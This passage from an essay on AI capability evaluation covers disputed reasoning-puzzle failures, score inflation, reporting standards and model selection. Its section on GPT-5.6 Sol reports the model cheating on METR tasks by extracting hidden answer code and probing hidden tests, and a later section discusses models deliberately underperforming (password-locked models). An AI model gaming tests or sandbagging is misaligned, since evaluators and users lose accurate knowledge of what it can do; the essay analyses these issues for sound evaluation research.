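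Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection in another way. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, over ten trials at each size. This is good evidence that output length was not the only obstacle, but it is less decisive than it looks. A model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out where it is in the plan, which may be harder than continuing a pattern it has just written.

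They also had two copies of Gemini try to solve the puzzle in conversation, which worked worse. The pair kept using many tokens and made mostly legal moves, but went in circles. So giving up too early was not the whole problem either, at least for Gemini.

Whether the failure is still real when the model may write code depends on what the evaluator wants to know. METR counts it as a tradeoff when a model does logic by hand that a program could do, and as a real failure when a model has difficulty with logic and has no alternative. Its basic elicitation includes a command line, so an evaluator interested in the best available system would let the model write the program. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to see whether the model could carry out the steps itself, and they compare this to a mathematics exam without a calculator. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure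 different things.

River Crossing was plainly flawed because the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. Lawsen says the models got zero for correctly recognising this, but gives no examples. Reading the answers would show whether a model replied "impossible", which deserved credit, or listed illegal moves, which was still wrong.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and a boat for two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the unsolvable versions in Apple's test don't explain the failure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any puzzle involving a boat for two, so the failure did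 not extend to all reasoning models of the time.

| Disputed failure | Category | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | Spurious: the answer doesn't fit | Raise the limit or drop the size |
| Tower of Hanoi, model stops early on purpose | Spurious | Tell it to continue and rerun |
| Tower of Hanoi, illegal moves at eight disks, no tools | Real | Leave it as a failure |
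| The same, when the question allows code | Tradeoff | Provide a command line and rerun |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | Spurious: no solution exists | Remove it |
| River Crossing, three pairs | Real for the models tested | Leave it, and test other models |
| Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle | Undecided | Correct the prompt and rerun |

The last row concerns another of Lawsen's objections. The prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but the grader accepted longer ones too. Some models may have failed while searching for a shorter solution than they needed to pass. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not re-test this puzzle.

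The surviving claim is narrower than "collapse of reasoning". Several reasoning models from the first half of 2025, working alone and without tools, could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple, sequentially dependent moves, even when given the method and enough space. In September 2025, *BeyondBench* (2025) found a similar limit in most open-source models, which failed completely with six or more disks.

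### Accumulated errors or missing reasoning?

A real failure can still have a less dramatic cause than an inability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors build up in *attention*, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

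$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. Suppose $r$ is 0.0001 and $c$ is the number of moves. Accuracy is then almost 100% for five disks, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. The noise rate is the same throughout, but the result looks like a sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on three models and eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in many cases, deviated systematically in some, and failed completely in one. The formula is also compatible with DeepSeek-R1 failing even when it did not choose words at random, because the proposed errors arise inside the calculation, before the model chooses a word.

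If they are right, the models may know the method but execute it imprecisely. That would weaken Apple's interpretation without making the failure spurious, since there would still be no easy fix for all such tasks. Raju and Netrapalli did reduce the error rate in one example by rewriting the prompt. If the same approach worked generally, the failure would belong in a different category.

A harness can also catch such errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Its harness asked for one move at a time, took votes among several answers, and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. The whole system succeeded, but the harness's designers had divided up the task and arranged the checking, so the result doesn't show that a model could have done those things alone.

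### How fixing failures can inflate a score

An evaluator who looks for excuses for a system's failures will usually find some. In the invented example below, a shop's assistant at first gets four of ten refund requests right.

| Request | First result | What the log reveals | Category | After sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Right | Nothing unusual | – | Right |
| 4 | Right | The instructions contained the answer | Spurious success | Wrong without the hint |
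| 5 | Wrong | The order lookup returned an error | Spurious | Right on rerun |
| 6 | Wrong | The assistant refused to discuss kitchen knives | Spurious | Wrong on rerun: it miscalculated the discount |
| 7 | Wrong | The answer key contradicted the returns policy | Spurious | Right with a corrected key |
| 8 | Wrong | It checked every item and ran out of tokens | Tradeoff | Wrong |
| 9 | Wrong | It miscounted the 14-day withdrawal window | Real | Wrong |
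| 10 | Wrong | It forgot an exchange mentioned earlier in the chat | Real | Wrong |

If the evaluator counts the three spurious failures as successes, the score rises from four to seven. If the evaluator instead fixes and reruns them, the score is six, because request 6 had a second problem that the first had hidden. Also checking the successes lowers the score to five. An evaluator who counts the spurious failures as successes and also patches the tradeoff can report eight. METR's rules for failures permit a score of either six or eight.

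Reruns can raise a score even when the fix does nothing. If the assistant has a chance $p$ of handling any request correctly, and the evaluator reruns a share $f$ of the failures, the expected score is

$$p + (1-p)\,f\,p$$

If the true success rate $p$ is 50% and the evaluator reruns half of the failures, the measured success rate is 62.5%. The extra 12.5 points come only from rerunning failed requests but not successful ones. The evaluator can avoid this by applying each fix to the whole test set and rerunning everything.

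METR guards more strongly against scoring a model too low than too high. Under its guidelines, researchers' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total, and the reviewer's checks described above apply to runs counted as failures. This makes sense if the danger is a company hiding what its model can do. It is less suitable for measuring progress, because scoring a new model generously and an old one strictly would create a false appearance of improvement. To measure progress, the evaluator should treat both models alike and publish the scores before and after sorting.

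### GPT-5.6 Sol and successes that came from cheating

Sorting successes can matter even more than sorting failures, as METR found when it measured the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it should complete half of the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

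$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $b$ is how steeply success falls with length, and $h$ is the time horizon. A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model completes every two-hour task half of the time. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

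METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. The table shows Sol's horizon under that rule and two alternatives. It also includes an invented model that, without cheating, completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. This model cheats in another 25% of its runs on the 16-hour tasks.

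| How cheating runs count | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 20 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 86 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The invented model's horizon changes more than eightfold, although only a quarter of its runs on long tasks are in dispute. If success falls only slightly between two-hour and 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve doesn't reach 50% until tasks are much longer. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and does not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would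 make it an enormous advance.

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol would not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have. Nobody knows which is true. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It would also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck, because it would exclude the runs the model was most likely to fail.

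The strict count is the right one for a customer. If the shop's assistant marked a refund case as closed in the database without paying anyone, the customer would still be waiting for the money. Finding and exploiting a weakness in a test does take skill, so someone worried about misuse can treat the same runs as evidence of a different capability.

METR's 2024 guidelines allow evaluators to alter and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become easier. Some of Sol's exploits probably meet the first condition. In January, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy exploits. Further repairs would bring the three counts closer together, until a model found a new exploit. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

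To judge Sol overall, METR relied instead on benchmark results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Testing elicitation on a model with a hidden skill

If a model still fails after elicitation, either it lacks the skill or the elicitation was too weak. Evaluators can check their elicitation methods on a *password-locked model*, which is trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on such a model. Ideally, the locked model's final score should match its score without the lock, but METR does not require this test.

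Let $s_{\text{locked}}$ be the model's score without the password, $s_{\text{open}}$ its score with it, and $s_{\text{elicited}}$ its score after elicitation by people who don't have the password. The share of the hidden skill that they recovered is

$$\frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

Suppose the model scores 20% when locked and 90% with the password. If further training without the password raises its score to 88%, the method has recovered 97% of the hidden skill. If the score reaches only 45%, the method has recovered 36% and could badly underestimate other models. The evaluator should also give the same training to a model that never had the skill, to check whether the training is teaching the skill from scratch.

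Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when further training ought to recover a skill that a model is holding back. The training tasks have to be ones on which the model also underperforms, and the training has to penalise underperformance. A few examples may then be enough, because "do your best" is a simple rule to learn, and developers can remove refusals with very few examples. But there are several ways for this to fail:

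- People may be unable to demonstrate good performance. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse.
- The model may hold back only on tasks missing from the training. If evaluators split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, a model that underperforms on just one of the test tasks may never have to unlearn it.
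- The model may recognise that people wrote the examples, and copy them during training without changing how it behaves on its own.
- With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, the model may avoid trying the strategies that would reveal the skill.

These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Experiments on password-locked models can answer only part of it, because these models were trained to underperform, and a model that underperforms for another reason might respond differently. The experiments also work only for skills that researchers can already observe by using the password.

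Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not underperform in such a targeted way. That is less reassuring now that METR has found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about how METR was testing it, although this does not show that Sol deliberately underperformed.

### Token budgets and the limits of "cannot"

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. In the protocol that accompanies the guidelines, METR recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a programmer who earns €50 an hour needs eight hours for a task, the model should have at least €800 worth of computing.

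Running the tasks with several budgets is more informative than choosing one. Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks with €10 each, 55% with €100 and 66% with €1,000. The score was still rising at the largest budget, so 66% is not a ceiling. If the results were instead 40%, 55% and 55%, a larger budget would probably not help in that harness.

A larger token budget that doesn't help in one setup might still help in another. The models Apple tested left much of their budget unused on the puzzles they failed, so a higher limit would have changed little. The harness that solved the 20-disk puzzle used its extra tokens to get several answers for each move and compare them.

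At the end of an evaluation, METR asks the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They do not have to rule out that another team would find one within a week by trying 100 strategies. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try to improve the result. A careful report of failure therefore states that a particular team, with a stated budget and the methods available at the time, could not get the model to do the task. The report is more convincing if the team's methods have also recovered most of the hidden skill of a password-locked model.

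How far such a result can be trusted as a limit depends on who else might try. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors can reasonably stand in for the lone attackers a company worries about, because they have more labour and probably more skill. But they are no substitute for the whole research community over the coming years. The company can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. If the model turns out to be more capable than it thought, the company can restrict access as long as the model is only on its own servers, but it can't take the model back once people have downloaded the weights.

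## Rules for selecting and reporting the system tested

A declaration like the one METR asks for is useful only if readers know which system the team tested and how. Two proposed standards specify what a report should disclose about this, and a European code also sets the minimum effort a company must put into testing.

### VERSIO-AI, for research papers

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote the VERSIO-AI checklist in response to their own audit. It is meant for papers that test an existing model on a practical task, and it has 13 items in four blocks:

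- Items 1 to 3 identify the model: the exact name that the provider exposes, the means of access, and the dates of the tests.
- Items 4 to 6 cover the model's tier and the reason for choosing it, the kind of claim the paper makes, and what the model was compared with.
- Items 7 to 11 cover the configuration: whether reasoning was on, how much effort the model used, its tools, its harness, and the prompts.
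- Items 12 and 13 cover the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Item 5 requires more than disclosure. Authors must declare whether their claim is about the frontier, deployment or a particular tier, and the declaration must suit the model. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini fails if it claims to describe the frontier, but it can pass by claiming to describe deployment, even if the authors don't show that anybody uses the model for the task.

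Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the model's exact name, the kind of claim, or whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these details take about 500 characters. In their companion specification, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing model name or test date. They acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

If a paper on Claude Sonnet 4 omits the test date, readers cannot tell whether the tests took place in August 2025, when some requests went to the wrong servers. Readers also need the reasoning status to know whether a poor result came from a model that was answering without reasoning first. Requiring all four details would add perhaps one sentence to a paper.

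VERSIO-AI is a proposal. The current version is open for comment for 60 days, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect changes to the items on the kind of claim and on sampling. So far they have only recommended that journals and funders use it. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028 to see whether reporting has improved.

### STREAM, for companies' reports on dangerous capabilities

Companies often publish a model report, also called a system card, alongside a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for how such reports should present tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies.

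Three of the criteria are about the system tested. The report must say whether any tested version was "identical to the version ultimately deployed", which safeguards were active in each evaluation, and how the evaluators elicited the model's performance. If Meta had reported the first of these when it announced Llama 4, readers would have known that the ranked version of Maverick was not the one they could download.

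For full credit, a company that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much that version differs in capability from the released one. A brief description in words is enough, since there is no established method for making this estimate. The company must also report how thoroughly it tried to get around the safeguards, the limits on time or tokens, and the sampling settings.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. A score without safeguards is not necessarily an upper limit. They cite an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards on two tests, possibly because the training that removed its refusals had damaged its performance.

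STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions, such as different tools, or a statement that nobody tried any. Publishing a score for each of two harnesses, as ARC Prize does, would meet this criterion. VERSIO-AI, by contrast, has no separate item on safeguards, so a paper could complete the checklist without revealing that a filter had blocked some answers.

STREAM is a voluntary standard. McCaslin and colleagues had five people use a draft of it to score two recent model reports, then clarified the wording. This is evidence that outsiders can apply the standard, but it doesn't show whether companies follow it.

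### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. Unlike VERSIO-AI and STREAM, it regulates the quality of the test as well as the report. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the main requirement is that companies use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The methods have to be as strong as those that likely misusers could manage, and they also have to fit the way the company expects people to use the model. They include changing the amount of computing, the harness and the tools, and training the model further.

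Someone planning an attack might remove the safeguards and let the model work for days, while an ordinary customer uses a chat window with the safeguards on. A company would therefore often need to test at least two configurations to meet the requirement, and a good result in one would not make up for omitting the other.

"State of the art" has no fixed meaning, and the standard rises as methods improve. Guidance from public bodies, such as the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, can help define the term.

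The Code also allows weaker tests in some cases. Companies may use less advanced methods if those methods conclusively rule out a systemic risk. The quick evaluations they run during development need not follow the detailed rules, but companies must still complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by demanding information or access, or by recalling a model. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from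 the AI policy research centre GovAI, predicts that the Code will serve as a benchmark for companies that have not signed.

There is some evidence of companies acting in line with the Code. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation and found examples such as flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability. These examples do not show that the Code caused the practice. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office. The Office has to protect confidential information, so the public may learn less from the Code than from STREAM.

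### Ways of choosing the models

None of this tells a researcher outside the companies which models to pick. Studies use several rules, and each suits a different question.

Charts of progress often include only models that set a record when they came out. This is a sensible way to measure how fast the best systems are improving, but it doesn't measure progress in cheaper or more popular ones. It also favours lucky scores, as picking the best variant did on Arena. Luck inflates record scores more when more models are tested, so a growing number of releases can make the trend line slightly too steep.

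The index behind the Frontier Lag audit makes a similar selection within each model. Gringras and Salahshoor explain that it takes a model's best result on each benchmark across reasoning settings and providers. That is reasonable for an upper limit, but the resulting value may not match any single system that anyone could use. This method also favors models that people have tested in many settings.

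Other studies choose models with a spread of abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether records of correctly solved easy tasks can predict a model's performance on harder ones. It uses eight models of varying ability from each period, because a method that always predicted high ability would look good in a sample of only strong models. The best method had a language model compare two records and judge which came from the more capable model. Its prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

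Models of widely varying ability are the right sample for testing a measurement method, but their average ability does not measure progress. In the study's estimates for science, the average ability of the eight models rose from 1.02 to 1.48 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the ability of the best model rose only from 1.55 to 1.76. Most of the difference between these increases comes from the weaker models, as the lowest score rose from 0.10 to 1.22. Including another small model in 2026 could have changed the average considerably.

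The sample also consisted mainly of open-weight models, because the makers of closed models often hide the reasoning that the method needs. Despite the spread of models, judges who had only models from late 2024 for comparison underestimated a new type, the first reasoning models of early 2025.

Testing the most used products shows what people typically get from AI. Which products those are depends on whether the researcher counts users, messages or completed tasks, and companies rarely publish all three. Usage figures also go out of date, though usually more slowly than a list of the systems with record scores.

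A provider's default settings are a good approximation of what users get if they change nothing. The saturation study used default settings, and medium effort where there was no default. But defaults reflect a company's decisions about speed and cost as well as quality, as Claude Code's lower default effort setting did in March 2026. Comparing two companies' models at their defaults therefore also compares those decisions.

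### Can AI draft a tenancy contract?

Suppose a researcher wants to answer this question for small landlords in one country. Two lawyers mark each contract without knowing who or what wrote it. A contract passes if it contains every required term and no unlawful ones, and fits the facts. The table gives one design for a claim about the best systems and another for a claim about typical use. All the results are invented.

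| | Best systems | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The leading general model from each of three developers, and one specialist legal product; 20 practice cases decide which goes on to the test | The three products that small landlords use most, according to a survey |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, a search tool for tenancy law, and a step in which the system checks its draft | Each landlord's own account and usual settings |
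| Users | A lawyer who enters all the facts and answers questions but does not correct the draft | 50 existing users of each product, who describe their own property and decide when the contract is finished |
| Test | 40 new cases, one draft each | 150 contracts |
| Result | 34 contracts pass (85%) | 40%, 60% and 80% pass, depending on the product |
| Permitted conclusion | In the week of the test, at least one available system could draft a sound contract in about 85% of such cases (95% confidence interval 71% to 93%), given full facts and a legal search tool | That month, about 51% of small landlords who used one of these products would have ended up with a sound contract (42% to 60%) |

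The specialist product is in the first sample because a general index can miss it. Gringras and Salahshoor quote Epoch AI's warning that narrow models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their field. Choosing the winner on the practice cases prevents luck in the selection from inflating the final result. With only 20 practice cases, the researcher might mistakenly pick the second-best system, but that would make the estimate too low rather than too high.

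For typical use, the researcher has to weight the three products. If 60% of the landlords use the first, 25% the second and 15% the third, the share of landlords with a sound contract is

$$0.60 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 60\% + 0.15 \times 80\% = 51\%$$

But perhaps the third product is built into a website for landlords with many flats, and accounts for half of all contracts. If the first accounts for 30% and the second for 20%, then 64% of *contracts* are sound. Both figures describe typical use, so researchers have to state whether their conclusion is about landlords or contracts.

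This design cannot show which product is best, because the products' users may differ as much as the software. Landlords who pay for a chatbot might also know more about tenancy law. To show whether AI helps at all, the study would also need a group of landlords who fill in a standard template. A researcher who cannot afford participants could enter a landlord's typical request at the default settings, but would then have to drop the claim about what landlords end up with.

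Neither design would show whether contracts improve as models become more capable in general. To find that out, the researcher would need to test models ranging from weak to strong on the same 40 cases.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document and justify the assumptions behind their measure of capability. Here, researchers might use the card to explain why a shared house with four tenants counts as much as a simple let to one person.

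### Cost, access and retired models

Testing the best models can be expensive, and Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to them. But marking can cost far more than running the model. The first tenancy design needs 120 drafts, 80 for practice and 40 for the test. At €2 each, the drafts cost €240. If both lawyers spend 20 minutes on each draft and charge €100 an hour, the marking costs €8,000, so a cheaper model would save less than 3% of the total. Cost is a stronger objection to testing the best models when a computer does the marking and the model works for hours, as in ARC-AGI-3.

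Funding does not always secure the access evaluators need. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU Code requires companies to give independent evaluators adequate access, for example to versions with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply if the company has already shown a model to be comparably safe, or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A university team without such an arrangement can test only publicly available systems, so its results can support claims about those systems but not about what an attacker could do with stolen weights.

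Models may also become unavailable before a study comes out. Readers can then see which model was tested if the study records the exact version and date, but they can't rerun the tests on it. The researcher can partly make up for this by publishing the cases, drafts and marks, and by including one open-weight model that others can run later. The researcher can also set aside money to test a successor. Repeating the 40 test cases on a newer model would cost about €2,750, nearly all of it for the lawyers, and would show whether the conclusion had already changed.

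### Whether a checklist improves the choice

A report can also follow a checklist and still test a badly chosen system. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. A reader who learns that the model's reasoning mode was turned off can at least discount the result, and a researcher who has to report that setting may reconsider it before running the test. But the benefit depends on having readers with the time and expertise to notice such flaws.

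VERSIO-AI is stricter because it requires the claim to fit the model tested. But authors who tested a small model can still pass by changing "frontier" to "deployment", so journals should ask for usage figures to support that label. The EU Code sets the highest standard for the test itself, but AI Office staff have to judge whether a company's elicitation was state of the art, and outsiders will rarely see the evidence.

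Voluntary disclosure by model developers has also been getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over the past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index (cited by Gringras and Salahshoor).

Even perfect disclosure in a methods section may not reach the people who repeat the result. The Oxford trial of health advice named all three of its models, but Reuters reported in its headline that "AI" was no better than other methods. Gringras and Salahshoor recognise that the problem often arises after publication, and they worry about doctors and officials who read only abstracts, yet they propose putting the essential details in the methods section. The words missing from their invented example of a misleading medical paper, "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search", would fit easily into an abstract.
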